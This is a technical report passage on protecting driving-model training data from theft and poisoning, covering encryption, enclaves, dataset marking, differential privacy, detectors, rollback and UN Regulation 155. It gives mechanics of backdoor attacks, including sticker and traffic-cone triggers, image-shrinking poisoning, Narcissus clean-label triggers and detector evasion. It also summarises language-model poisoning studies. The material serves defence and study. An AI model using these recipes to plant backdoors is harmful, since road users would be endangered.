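Encrypting a disk protects the data if somebody steals the disk, but not if somebody logs in, because the server decrypts files for any account with permission. The intruders at Fireworks AI had valid credentials. Using a separate key for each dataset limits what such an intruder gets. The maker keeps the keys in a key service on other machines. That service releases the key for a dataset, such as German road signs, only to the accounts of people currently working on it.

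The maker can also divide the database so that no single account, not even an administrator's, can copy all of it. Suppose it distributes a million scenes at random over 20 stores. Each store then holds a fair sample of the whole. If a thief finds no cyclists in snow in one store, he can be 95 per cent sure that the whole database has fewer than 60 such scenes, because

(19/20)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the maker divides the scenes by country instead, a thief who steals the Norwegian store gets every Norwegian scene but learns little about gaps in the Spanish data. Either way, he may have enough data to train a surrogate model, since simple surrogates worked almost as well when Demontis and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth.

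A third option is to store pictures, labels and positions separately and link them only by random numbers. Pictures alone are close to what anyone with a camera could collect. The labels need more protection, since a thief can count the classes from them alone.

Training uses all of this together, so one account must be able to read everything. The maker can reserve that account for the training program, prevent people from logging in to it, and run the program on a network with no outside connection.

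### Engineers and labellers

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into machine-learning operations, defines eight roles and their security duties. Most people in these roles could do their work without seeing the recordings. A data engineer can move encrypted files through the pipeline, a DevOps engineer needs the finished model, and a security engineer needs the access logs. A data scientist has to look at scenes the model gets wrong, but can view them on the maker's servers without downloading them.

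People should lose access to the training database when they finish the task that requires it, and at the latest when they leave the job. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for tracing datasets, cites a report by the company Tessian that when they left their jobs, 40 per cent of US employees took data they had generated. The figure isn't specific to training data.

Labellers can work on pictures without having copies of them. At an isolated workplace, the files stay on the maker's server, which sends the workstation only what appears on the screen. The workstation has no internet access, copy function or usable USB port, and supervisors keep phones out of the room so that nobody photographs the screen. Someone who labels at home in Medellín can't meet these conditions, so a maker that insists on them has to pay for a labelling centre. The maker should also inspect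 the site and forbid the contractor to subcontract the work.

A labelling assignment can reveal a weakness, as it did when Tesla asked labellers to mark objects in garages. The maker can hide the subject of an assignment by mixing in ordinary scenes, but if half of the pictures in each batch are only cover, the labelling bill doubles unless the maker needs those labels anyway. The maker can also show labellers only the part of a picture around a sign, though they then can't tell which lane the sign applies to. Software that drafts the labels reduces the number of people involved, but an outside labelling platform is one more company that holds the data.

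### Export limits and deletion

A limit on daily downloads slows theft. If each account can export 200 gigabytes a day, copying the 130 terabytes found at Nexar takes one account 650 days. The limit also has to apply to all accounts together, or an intruder with ten accounts needs only 65 days. Logs should record who opened which dataset and how much they read, because alarms for unusual access depend on this information. Someone other than the database administrators should keep the logs.

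Deleting data that nobody needs leaves less to steal. For deletion, NSA lists overwriting, erasing the storage blocks, and cryptographic erasure, in which the owner destroys the key so the encrypted files can't be read. Destroying the key also makes backups and suppliers' copies unreadable, unless someone saved them in decrypted form. The dataset needs its own key, since otherwise the maker would lose everything else encrypted with that key. The maker has to keep some recordings because investigators may need them after a crash.

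### Metadata, labelling rules and coverage statistics

Export limits don't protect the small files that reveal gaps in the training data. A table of scene counts for the 1,125 pairs of conditions in the earlier example is about 20 kilobytes, and a labelling guide is a few megabytes.

The NSA advises organisations to secure their metadata, but mainly because missing or altered metadata makes a model unreliable. It also recommends classifying data by sensitivity and, in general, classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. On that principle, reports of the model's errors and pictures from a generator trained on the recordings deserve as much protection as the recordings. The coverage table deserves more protection than any single recording counted in it.

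The maker can give each labeller only the rules for the current task, and keep the full guide and the coverage table off the company wiki. An engineer with access to the search function can still rebuild the coverage table without exporting a picture, by counting the scenes for each combination of conditions, such as a cyclist in snow at night. Since safety engineers need these numbers, the maker may prefer to log such searches rather than block them, and look for accounts used to search one combination after another.

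### Confidential computing during training

The training program needs decrypted pictures, which a cloud provider's administrators could normally read in the server's memory. Confidential computing runs the program in an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates and whose memory it encrypts with keys that the operating system doesn't have. Before the maker's key service releases a dataset key, it checks a signed statement from the hardware about which software has started. This check, called attestation, fails if the training program has been modified.

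Measurements of how much enclaves slow training differ widely. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that each round of training on four graphics processors (GPUs) took 8.68 times as long on average with enclaves as without. GPUs training a model together constantly exchange gradients, usually by passing them around a ring. This takes 2(n − 1) steps for n GPUs, or six steps for four, and at every step each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. The slowdown was largest for the language model GPT-2-XL, at 41.6 times, but sending fewer, larger packets reduced it to 3.03 times.

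Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed training on eight GPUs by only 10 to 13 per cent. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure. The two studies also used different models and software, and divided the work between the GPUs differently, so a car maker would have to measure the slowdown in its own training. Feeding in video shouldn't be the main obstacle, because Asad and Grunseid recorded about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted connection to each GPU, enough for some 1,600 uncompressed full-HD pictures a second.

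Neither study tests whether the enclave keeps attackers out. Asad and Grunseid assume that it does, and Lee and colleagues exclude side channels, which let an attacker infer data from signs such as timing. An enclave also doesn't protect the data from the people who write the training program. If the approved program copies pictures into a log file, attestation won't detect it, because attestation checks only that the approved program is running.

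### Decoys and radioactive data

A decoy is a record that no legitimate task requires. The maker might create a folder called "night failures, unresolved" and set an alarm that goes off when anyone opens it. Since no one has a legitimate reason to open it, false alarms should be rare. Decoys can also identify the source of a leak. If the maker adds a different nonexistent sign to each supplier's copy, it can tell which supplier a stolen copy came from when that copy turns up online. The maker has to keep a list of the decoys so it can remove them before training.

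Thieves may publish a model trained on the data instead of the data itself. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mark that survives training. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of features, and its last layer compares those features with one vector of weights for each class. The owner picks a secret random direction u for each class and slightly changes the pixels of some pictures of that class so that their features shift along u. Training on these pictures tilts the class's weight vector w towards u, so a shift along u slightly raises the model's score for the class.

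To test a suspect model, the owner calculates the cosine of the angle between u and w, after matching the suspect's features to those of the model used for marking. If the suspect never saw the marks, u is just a random direction, and in d dimensions

average of cos(u, w) = 0, standard deviation = 1/√d

With 512 features, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 is more than four standard deviations from zero and would occur by chance about three times in a million. Combining the results for all classes makes the test stronger.

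Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, use pictures of random noise as secret keys, each with a randomly chosen label. They alter a few training pictures so that a model trained on them tends to give the chosen label for each key. To test a suspect model, they check whether the chosen label is among its ten most likely answers for each key. With 1,000 classes, this should happen for 1 per cent of the keys if the model was not trained on the altered pictures. For comparison, they also put undisguised copies of the keys into the training data. They used ImageNet.

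| Mark | Access to the suspect model | Pictures marked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Parameters | 1% | Odds of a chance result from 1 in 138 to 1 in 8 million, depending on the network |
| Radioactive data | Outputs only | about 20% | Detectable |
| Taggants, both sides train alike | Ten best answers | 0.1% | 87.5% of keys |
| Taggants, different type of network | Ten best answers | 0.1% | 7.5 to 12.5% of keys |
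| Open decoys | Ten best answers | 0.01% | 100% of keys |

Undisguised decoys, such as pictures of pure noise, work best, but anyone who looks through the data can find and remove them. Sablayrolles and colleagues say their mark survives only if the copier isn't looking for it. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a determined copier can remove the marks of all eleven methods tested. Du and colleagues add that radioactive marks are weaker when there are few classes or few pictures per class, and that almost all research on such tracing concerns image classification. It is therefore uncertain how well the marks would work in a model that draws boxes and lanes.

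The owner can also accuse the wrong person. A watermark test in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) flagged models that had not been trained on the protected data. Bouaziz and colleagues can calculate the risk of a false accusation because they draw the labels at random. With ten keys, a model not trained on the data gets two or more right about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the owner should require more than two.

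For a car maker, the main limitation of radioactive data is that detecting its use requires access to the suspect model. A competitor's model can be tested if it is sold in a product, but an attacker can train a surrogate at home and never release it. Radioactive data may therefore deter a supplier from reusing recordings, but it will hardly ever reveal an attacker who is preparing an adversarial patch for a road sign.

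Marks can also harm the maker's own model. *HoneyImage* (2025) warns that marks that work as backdoors may reduce the model's accuracy, and Du and colleagues point out that an attacker who discovers the trigger can use it. A safety-critical system shouldn't contain a backdoor, even one its maker planted. The maker can avoid the problem by marking only the copies it sends to suppliers, attaching the returned labels to the clean originals, and training on those originals.

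### Federated learning

With federated learning, recordings never leave the car, so there is no central store of video to steal. The maker sends the current model to many cars, each car trains it briefly on its own recordings, and a server averages the resulting changes into a new model. However, nobody is there to draw boxes around signs in the recordings, so this works best where the label comes from the driving itself, such as how the driver steered.

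The changes that a car sends can reveal its data. Take a simple layer that computes z = Wx + b from an input x, with weights W and offsets b. If the car trains on one example, the gradients are

∂ℓ/∂W = (∂ℓ/∂z) xᵀ and ∂ℓ/∂b = ∂ℓ/∂z

Dividing a row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the offset gradient gives the layer's input, x. If the row is (0.10, 0.45) and the entry is 0.5, the input was (0.2, 0.9). When this is the network's first layer, x is the picture. Recovering a picture is harder in practice, because most vision networks start with a different kind of layer and a car normally averages its gradients over many pictures. The labels are easier to recover because, with the usual loss function, the offset gradient in the last layer is negative for the correct class and positive for all others. Even averaged over many pictures, these gradients roughly indicate which signs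 the car has encountered most often.

NSA recommends secure multi-party computation for this kind of training. In a simple version, one car adds a large random number to its update and another subtracts the same number. Each update looks random on its own, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates, so only the combined update is revealed. The server still holds a model that reflects all of the cars' data, and every participating car receives a copy.

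### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which weakens membership inference, has an exact definition. Let M be a training method that involves chance, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one record. M is differentially private with budget ε if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Practical versions usually add a small probability, δ, to the right-hand side. With ε = 1 and no δ, no model can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the picture of the speed-limit sign in the database as without it. This guarantee would therefore apply the same limit to the likelihood ratio in the membership test described earlier, which was about 20.

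Engineers achieve this with noisy gradient training. For each batch of B pictures, they calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for every picture, shorten any that is longer than a limit C, and add random noise to the sum:

g = (1/B) × ( Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise )

The noise has a standard deviation of σC for each parameter, which is enough to mask the contribution of any one picture. It also masks much of what the model should learn. For example, with a batch of 100 pictures, a model with a million parameters, and C and σ both equal to 1, the average of the shortened gradients has a length of at most 1, while the noise in that average has a length of about 10. The noise partly cancels over many batches. A batch of 10,000 pictures would reduce its length to about 0.1, but would take far more computing.

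Du and colleagues, who tested σ values of 0.8 and 1, report that noisy training severely degraded the models. Sablayrolles and colleagues mention that others had trained deep networks with ε = 1, but on small collections such as handwritten digits and house numbers. NSA also notes the conflict between accuracy and protection against membership inference. Accuracy is likely to fall most for rare signs, because a sign with 20 pictures contributes only 20 shortened gradients against the same noise. Membership inference identifies these pictures most easily, but the car also has to recognise those signs.

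The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records. For k records, the budget grows to kε, so with ε = 1 the factor for 20 pictures is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is practically no guarantee. It is weaker still for a whole collection of leaked dashcam video.

Noise of this kind doesn't hide facts about the population, because they rest on thousands of records. Suppose the maker publishes the number of scenes for each condition and adds noise with ε = 1, which typically changes a count by about one. A database with 40,000 daytime scenes and no night scenes might then show 40,001 and 1. Readers can't tell from these counts whether a particular recording is in the database, but they can see that it has few or no night scenes. The noise also doesn't hide what an attacker needs to train a surrogate, which is how speed-limit signs generally look to the camera, because a differentially private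 model has to learn that too in order to work. Nor does it protect the stored recordings if the attacker copies them, because the maker adds the noise during training and not to the files.

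## Tampering with training data, and how to detect and prevent it

An attacker who can write to a training database can teach the model a mistake he chooses, instead of searching for inputs it already gets wrong. This is easier if he can read the data first. A backdoor needs a trigger that is absent from the clean data, because otherwise the model learns from clean examples to ignore it. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, searched common traffic datasets to make sure that their trigger, a particular arrangement of traffic cones, didn't occur there. An attacker with a copy of the maker's own database can check the data that the model will be trained on.

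An attacker who knows the training data can also work out what the maker is likely to accept. Selection software favours scenes that fill a gap, so if the database has few pictures of signs in rain at dusk, the attacker can submit exactly those. If it contains 50 such pictures, 20 poisoned ones would make up 29 per cent of the group, a far larger share than in a common class.

Ding, Tian and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, describe three ways an attacker can poison a model. An insider or a competitor's spy can add or replace files, an intruder can break into the training system or the rented cloud, and a stranger can publish a poisoned model in the hope that a small company will build on it. Han and colleagues add that staff at an annotation firm can change the labels. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, list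 several real incidents, such as users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive statements, but these involve chatbots and search engines rather than vehicles.

### A problem on two levels

Cinà and colleagues describe poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. If D is the clean data, P the poisoned records and w the model's parameters, a general version is

w*(P) = the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

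choose P to minimise A(w*(P))

The maker's engineers solve the first line by minimising the training loss L on whatever the database contains. The attacker solves the second line, where A is his own loss and is low when the trained model fails in the way he wants. For a backdoor, A must also penalise mistakes on inputs without the trigger, because the maker would otherwise notice them.

In an invented example, the model is a single number, the typical width of a lane, and training minimises the squared error. The best number is then the average. An attacker who can add 10 measurements of width v to 990 honest ones, and wants to raise the average from 3.5 to 3.6 metres, has to solve

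(990 × 3.5 + 10v) / 1,000 = 3.6

The answer is 13.5 metres. To calculate it, the attacker had to read the data to find the number of honest measurements and their average. A lane that wide would probably also attract attention.

A neural network has no such formula. To evaluate one candidate P exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on D and P together, then change P slightly and train again. In practice he trains a surrogate model, on D or a substitute dataset, and adjusts the poisoned pictures until they move its parameters in the direction he wants. The method that takes the least computation involves no optimisation. The attacker picks a trigger, changes some labels and relies on the maker's training to link the trigger to those labels.

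### From a sticker to a misread stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used this method on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs. They wanted a model to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note. They copied pictures of stop signs and pasted the square onto each copy, using the box that annotators had drawn around the sign to get the position and size right. Then they changed the copies' labels to "speed limit" and added them to the training data.

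These copies produce a high loss early in training. The model can't fix this by classifying every stop sign as a speed limit, because it would then misclassify the clean stop signs. The square is the only consistent difference between the two groups, so training adjusts the parameters until the model's output depends on whether the square is present. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

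The maker would next test the model on clean pictures. It would pass, because its average accuracy was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a model without the backdoor. It classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3 per cent of the time. The attacker only has to put a sticker on a sign to activate the backdoor on the road. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

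That was a single photograph, and the model distinguished only three kinds of sign. The average can also hide a side effect. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, a drop that a maker testing each class separately could well have noticed.

### What the attacker has to know

Gu and colleagues needed to know little about the rest of the data for this attack, but a real attacker would have to get wrong labels past whoever checks them. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct and the attacker changes only the picture, too slightly for people to notice. This is harder because the model can learn to classify a picture of a bird from the bird itself, without learning the trigger. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that an arbitrary trigger worked only when they added it to an extreme share of the target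 class, such as 70 per cent.

Three older clean-label attacks, Label-Consistent, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, get around this by using more knowledge of the training data. Zeng and colleagues designed their attack, Narcissus, to need less knowledge.

| Attack | Labels | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | Some pictures and control over their labels |
| Label-Consistent | Correct | Pictures from all classes, to make the target class's own features harder to learn |
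| Hidden Trigger | Correct | A network that extracts features, ideally trained on all classes |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | Surrogates trained on all classes |
| Narcissus | Correct | Pictures from the target class and some public pictures of other things |

A Narcissus attacker computes a trigger that already looks like the target class to a model. He trains a surrogate on public pictures, continues briefly with his examples of the target class t, and then searches for the faint pattern δ that minimises

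Σ ℓ(x + δ, t, ŵ)

over all of those examples. Adding δ makes every bird look even more like a bird to the surrogate. He adds it to a few pictures of birds and submits them with their correct labels. In operation, he adds the same pattern to other objects, at up to three times the strength.

Poisoning 25 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 made the model classify 97 per cent of non-bird test pictures as birds when they contained the trigger. On a dataset of faces, poisoning three of 12,454 pictures gave a success rate of 99.9 per cent. With equally few poisoned pictures, none of the three older clean-label attacks exceeded 6 per cent on any dataset, even though Zeng and colleagues gave them all the training data.

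A labeller who receives only speed-limit signs has all the maker's data that Narcissus requires, so keeping the rest of the database from him doesn't help. The attack still succeeded 86 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 when the surrogate was trained only on public pictures of other subjects. Most of these tests used small pictures and a surrogate with the same architecture as the target.

### Lanes, rain and a yellow helmet

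Han and colleagues tested backdoors on four lane-detection models. Their trigger was two traffic cones close together in the neighbouring lane, one upright and one lying on its side. They pasted the cones into training pictures and redrew the lane boundary in the wrong direction. Poisoning 20 of the 3,626 pictures (0.6 per cent) made the predicted direction of travel wrong by 16 to 25 degrees on average when the cones were in view, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for clean models. Poisoning 100 pictures hardly increased the error.

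A second version of the attack needs no wrong annotations. Camera pictures are larger than the input a model accepts, so software shrinks them before training. The simplest way to reduce a picture to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel in sixteen. An attacker who alters only those pixels can submit a picture of a right-hand bend that shrinks to a picture of a left-hand bend with cones. The annotation still shows a right-hand bend. More common methods blend several pixels but give some of them far more weight than others. The altered picture must suit the method the maker uses, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two methods, so an attacker who doesn't know which can submit a version for each. In a road test, an unmanned vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one and drove into the trees.

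In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used spots of mud on the road or lens as a trigger that still works when the viewpoint or weather changes. But mud also gets onto lenses by accident, so the maker might discover such a backdoor before the attacker uses it.

An attacker can also poison a model that only prepares images for other models. Ding and colleagues trained a network to remove raindrops from camera images and also to turn a red traffic light green. A perception model that interprets the cleaned image perfectly will still report a green light.

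More recent attacks target models that predict or plan. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a world model, which predicts how a traffic scene will develop so that the car can plan for it. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, whom the poisoned model leaves out of its prediction. The attack affected the car's planned path in 86.2 per cent of cases. Poisoning 5 per cent of the training data worked considerably better than poisoning 2.5 per cent. A rider in blue also set off the backdoor in 24.6 per cent of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4 per cent, so ordinary testing with cyclists might reveal a problem.

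*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1 per cent of the demonstrations made robot-control models perform the attacker's chosen movement 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent for the best earlier attack. But part of the gain comes from changing how training updates the model, so an attacker who could only alter the data would not achieve the full gain.

### Web collections and the 250 documents

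An attacker can also poison the web pictures used to train a public backbone. Large web collections are lists of picture addresses with captions, so whoever owns an address when a developer downloads the collection decides which picture the developer gets. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite work by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains. The developer can detect a swapped picture if the list includes a hash of each original, a short fingerprint computed from the file.

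For language models, the number of poisoned records seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

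If this held for perception models, collecting more data would not dilute a backdoor. It may not hold, because a trigger phrase is identical every time, whereas a sticker looks different depending on distance, angle and light, and the model has to recognise it in all of these forms. A stop sign with a sticker also still looks like a stop sign, and thousands of clean examples teach the model to classify it as one, while clean text doesn't teach a language model what should follow a phrase that never occurs there. On the other hand, engineers usually train perception models in many passes over the data, so they train on each poisoned picture repeatedly.

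The strength of the trigger matters as well. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger has to be when the poisoned share is π. For a simplified model that adapts its features to the data, as modern networks do, the required strength α follows

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the clean data grows twentyfold while the number of poisoned pictures stays the same, the trigger has to be about 2.1 times as strong. For a model with fixed features, where the exponent is −1/2, it has to be 4.5 times as strong. The calculation describes a single artificial neuron, but tests on three collections of small pictures also showed that networks which learn features need a weaker trigger than models with fixed features. People will notice a sticker that is too large, so more clean data may offer some protection.

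Experiments on models that combine pictures and text suggest that poisoning a tiny share of the training data isn't always enough to plant a backdoor. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image triggers failed completely when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that had performed poorly at 1 per cent became reliable at about 5 per cent. Both results are compatible with the findings of Souly and colleagues, because poisoning a smaller share of the same dataset also means poisoning fewer pictures.

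*SilentCall* (2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data, in 161 runs that trained a language model to use software tools. The number again mattered more, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't hold even for all language models. To find the figure for a perception model, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned pictures fixed while increasing the size of a driving dataset.

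### Provenance, signatures and hash trees

A provenance record lists which car and camera made a recording, when it arrived, which software altered it and who labelled it. If the maker discovers that somebody hijacked a labeller's account, it can use the record to find every label added or changed from that account. The record can't reveal problems that existed before its first entry, so if an attacker stages a scene and a genuine car records it, the provenance will look normal.

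To protect the records and files from later changes, the maker computes a hash of each version of the dataset and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the data has changed since it was signed. The check can't detect earlier poisoning, so if a labeller submits poisoned pictures before the maker signs the dataset, the poisoned version will pass every later check. An intruder who gets the private key could also sign an altered version, so the maker should store the key separately from the data and require two people to approve each signature.

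Hashing the whole database to check one picture would take far too long. In a hash tree, the maker hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left child, right child)

In a Merkle tree, each file is hashed, and the hashes are combined in pairs, level by level, until a single hash, the root, is left. The root is then signed. A dataset of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) files has 20 levels above the files' hashes. To check one file, a training machine computes its hash, combines it with the neighbouring hash, and repeats this at each level up to the root. If the file is unchanged, the result should match the signed root. The check needs only 20 neighbouring hashes, which at 32 bytes each add up to 640 bytes of extra data.

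The tree also helps the maker find what changed between two versions. If their roots differ, the maker compares the two halves, then the halves of whichever half differs, and finds a single changed file in 20 steps. The tree has to include the labels as well as the pictures, or an attacker could relabel a stop sign without changing any hash. The maker should also sign the training software and its settings, because the shrinking attack depends on a harmless step in that software, and an intruder who can modify the software can poison the data after the check.

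### Second labellers and fleet uploads

Signing comes too late if the labels are already wrong. With dual labelling, two people label the same picture independently, ideally at different firms, and a third decides if they disagree. Labelling everything twice doubles the cost, so a maker might do it for a random 10 per cent. If a dishonest labeller changes 20 labels, as many as the lane attack needed, the chance that none of them is in the checked sample is

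0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

For 100 labels, it is about 0.003 per cent. But a single wrong label looks like an honest mistake, so the maker has to record disagreements by labeller and look for patterns, such as one person whose errors are always stop signs labelled as speed limits. Two labellers may also accept the same wrong suggestion from the automatic labelling software.

Dual labelling doesn't detect clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of pictures poisoned this way. The shrinking attack is easier to expose, because annotators would see the wrong bend if the maker showed them the picture at the size the model receives.

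Pictures from customers' cars need their own checks. Each car can sign its uploads with a key stored in protected hardware, which prevents outsiders from submitting files under its name. The maker can compare the video with the radar data, the map and recordings by other cars at the same place. It can also limit how many scenes it accepts from each car, but with a limit of five, an attacker needs only four cars to submit 20 pictures.

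The car's signature doesn't prove that the scene was genuine. An attacker can put an object in front of his own car, and if he controls its computer, he may be able to sign invented video. People who label the scene will normally correct the deception. The risk is greater when the label comes from the driving itself, because an attacker could steer left every time a certain pattern lies on the road. Comparing his steering with that of other drivers at the same place would expose this, unless he is the only driver there.

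### Detectors, and attackers who know them

Software can search for poisoned pictures that people miss. Some filters look for pictures whose features are unusual for their class. In research cited in *SAGE*, none of five such criteria picked out clean CIFAR-10 pictures precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. These filters can miss poisoned pictures with ordinary features. They can also remove clean pictures of rare road signs, which often look unusual, and so create the gaps that coverage analysis was meant to close.

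Other detectors compare the data with a trusted set that people have verified as clean. In the cited research, five of them failed when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned. One detector with 100 trusted pictures failed when a single picture was poisoned. An attacker who has read the database may know which pictures are in the trusted set, so the maker should keep that list secret and protect the set more strictly than the rest of the data.

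The method in *SAGE* uses a small set of verified pictures that includes some known to be poisoned. It measures the similarity sⱼ between a new picture and each verified one, and calculates

poison score = Σ exp(τsⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

where gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how much the closest matches count. If τ is 5 and the new picture has a similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned picture and of 0.7 and 0.5 to two clean ones, its score is 0.67.

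On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures in triggerless attacks aimed at a single test picture, and it discarded less than 2 per cent of the data. It also suppressed clean-label backdoors, including Narcissus, without removing too much data, which none of the rival methods managed. But the maker needs a few confirmed poisoned examples to use it, and usually won't have any until somebody has discovered the attack. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning up after an incident than to initial detection.

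Attackers adapt to the detectors they know about. The original Narcissus trigger contained fine, rapidly changing patterns, and a detector that looks for these found it easily. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the trigger to smoother patterns, the detector no longer worked well. They also report that several popular methods for removing backdoors from a trained model failed to stop their attack reliably. The trigger resembles the target class's real features so closely that these methods damage the model's accuracy before they remove the backdoor.

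Neural Cleanse and STRIP don't apply to lane detectors, because both defences rely on classes and a lane detector has none. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class, and STRIP examines how the predicted class changes when the defender blends pictures together. Han and colleagues tried pruning instead, which removes rarely active neurons. Light pruning left the backdoor in place, and heavy pruning ruined lane detection on clean pictures as well. Both groups were testing defences against their own attacks, so they had little reason to tune the defences carefully.

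A last filter can check inputs while the system is in use. CleanSight, the defence in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, looks for pictures that draw the model's attention away from the question's text. It reduced the success rate of three attacks from almost 100 per cent to 0, but wrongly flagged 2 to 5 per cent of clean inputs. At 4 per cent, a camera delivering 30 pictures a second would cause more than one false alarm a second.

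### Rollback and retraining

After finding tampering, the maker can restore the last signed version from before the attacker's first change. Provenance records help to date that change, and the hash tree shows which files differ. The maker can then check the newer files and add back those it trusts. If it dates the intrusion too late, the restored version will still contain some poisoned data, and 20 poisoned pictures may be enough to compromise a lane detector.

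The maker also has to train a new model from a clean starting point, because further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned network on clean Swedish signs, it recognised 74.9 per cent of ordinary signs but only 61.6 per cent of those with the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. A maker that knows the trigger can paste it into test pictures to check whether the new model still reacts to it.

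Until the new model is ready, cars on the road need to either run an older, clean model or restrict the affected function. The older model brings back weaknesses that the maker has since corrected, and an attacker who has read the old error reports knows what they are.

Rollback also requires the maker to keep old versions for longer than an intrusion might go unnoticed. This conflicts with deleting data to limit what thieves can steal. If the maker has destroyed the decryption key for last year's recordings, it can still use a signed root hash to recognise a genuine copy of that version, but it can't restore the data from the hash.

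## What standards and laws require in vehicles and other critical systems

New cars in the EU need cybersecurity approval, but the regulation governing that approval doesn't mention training data. Voluntary standards cover training data in detail, but mostly to keep it accurate and complete, and the EU's AI Act applies to cars only indirectly. How well a carmaker must protect its training data therefore depends largely on how it and the approval authority interpret requirements written for other kinds of data.

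### The threat list in UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), binds makers in the countries that apply it, which include the EU members and Japan but not the United States. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A maker needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment for each type of vehicle. The authority must refuse approval if the maker failed to consider any of the threats listed in Annex 5.

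One of these threats is the loss or compromise of "vehicle related data held on back-end servers", the computers outside the car that exchange data with it. The annex lists five ways this can happen. Staff can abuse their privileges, as Tesla's labellers did, or an intruder can get in over the internet, as at Nexar. A cloud provider can lose the data, somebody can plug a USB stick into the server, or an administrator can share files by mistake, as at Toyota. Each matching mitigation is one sentence long. The one for mistaken sharing requires the maker to apply security controls that prevent data breaches, and refers to OWASP, a community that publishes security advice, for examples. The annex leaves the maker to decide whether to use separate keys, split holdings or download limits.

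The regulation doesn't define "vehicle related data". Recordings from customers' cars probably qualify, but a labelling guide on a contractor's server may not. A careful maker will include the guide in its risk assessment anyway, because the assessment has to cover supplier risks and "any other relevant risk". An authority that checks only the listed threats might not notice if a maker left the guide out.

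The annex covers attacks on the model less well. Its closest entry to an altered road sign is the manipulation of what a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. The mitigation it lists is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which doesn't protect against a sticker on a public sign. For a different threat, the annex suggests comparing data from several sources, which would be more useful here.

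The entry in the regulation's list closest to poisoning is software that somebody manipulates before an update, while the update process itself is intact. The listed mitigation is a secure update procedure. But a maker that trains on poisoned data will itself sign the poisoned model, so the car accepts the update as genuine. For training data, the list therefore matters less than the regulation's general clause, which requires a maker to find another appropriate mitigation if the listed one is not sufficient.

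The approval process also creates sensitive documents. Makers must keep material that supports the risk assessment available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. A maker that uses its coverage table to show which conditions the model has learned must therefore keep that table long after the recordings are gone. The regulation lets the maker keep additional material on its own premises and open it for inspection, so it doesn't have to hand the table over.

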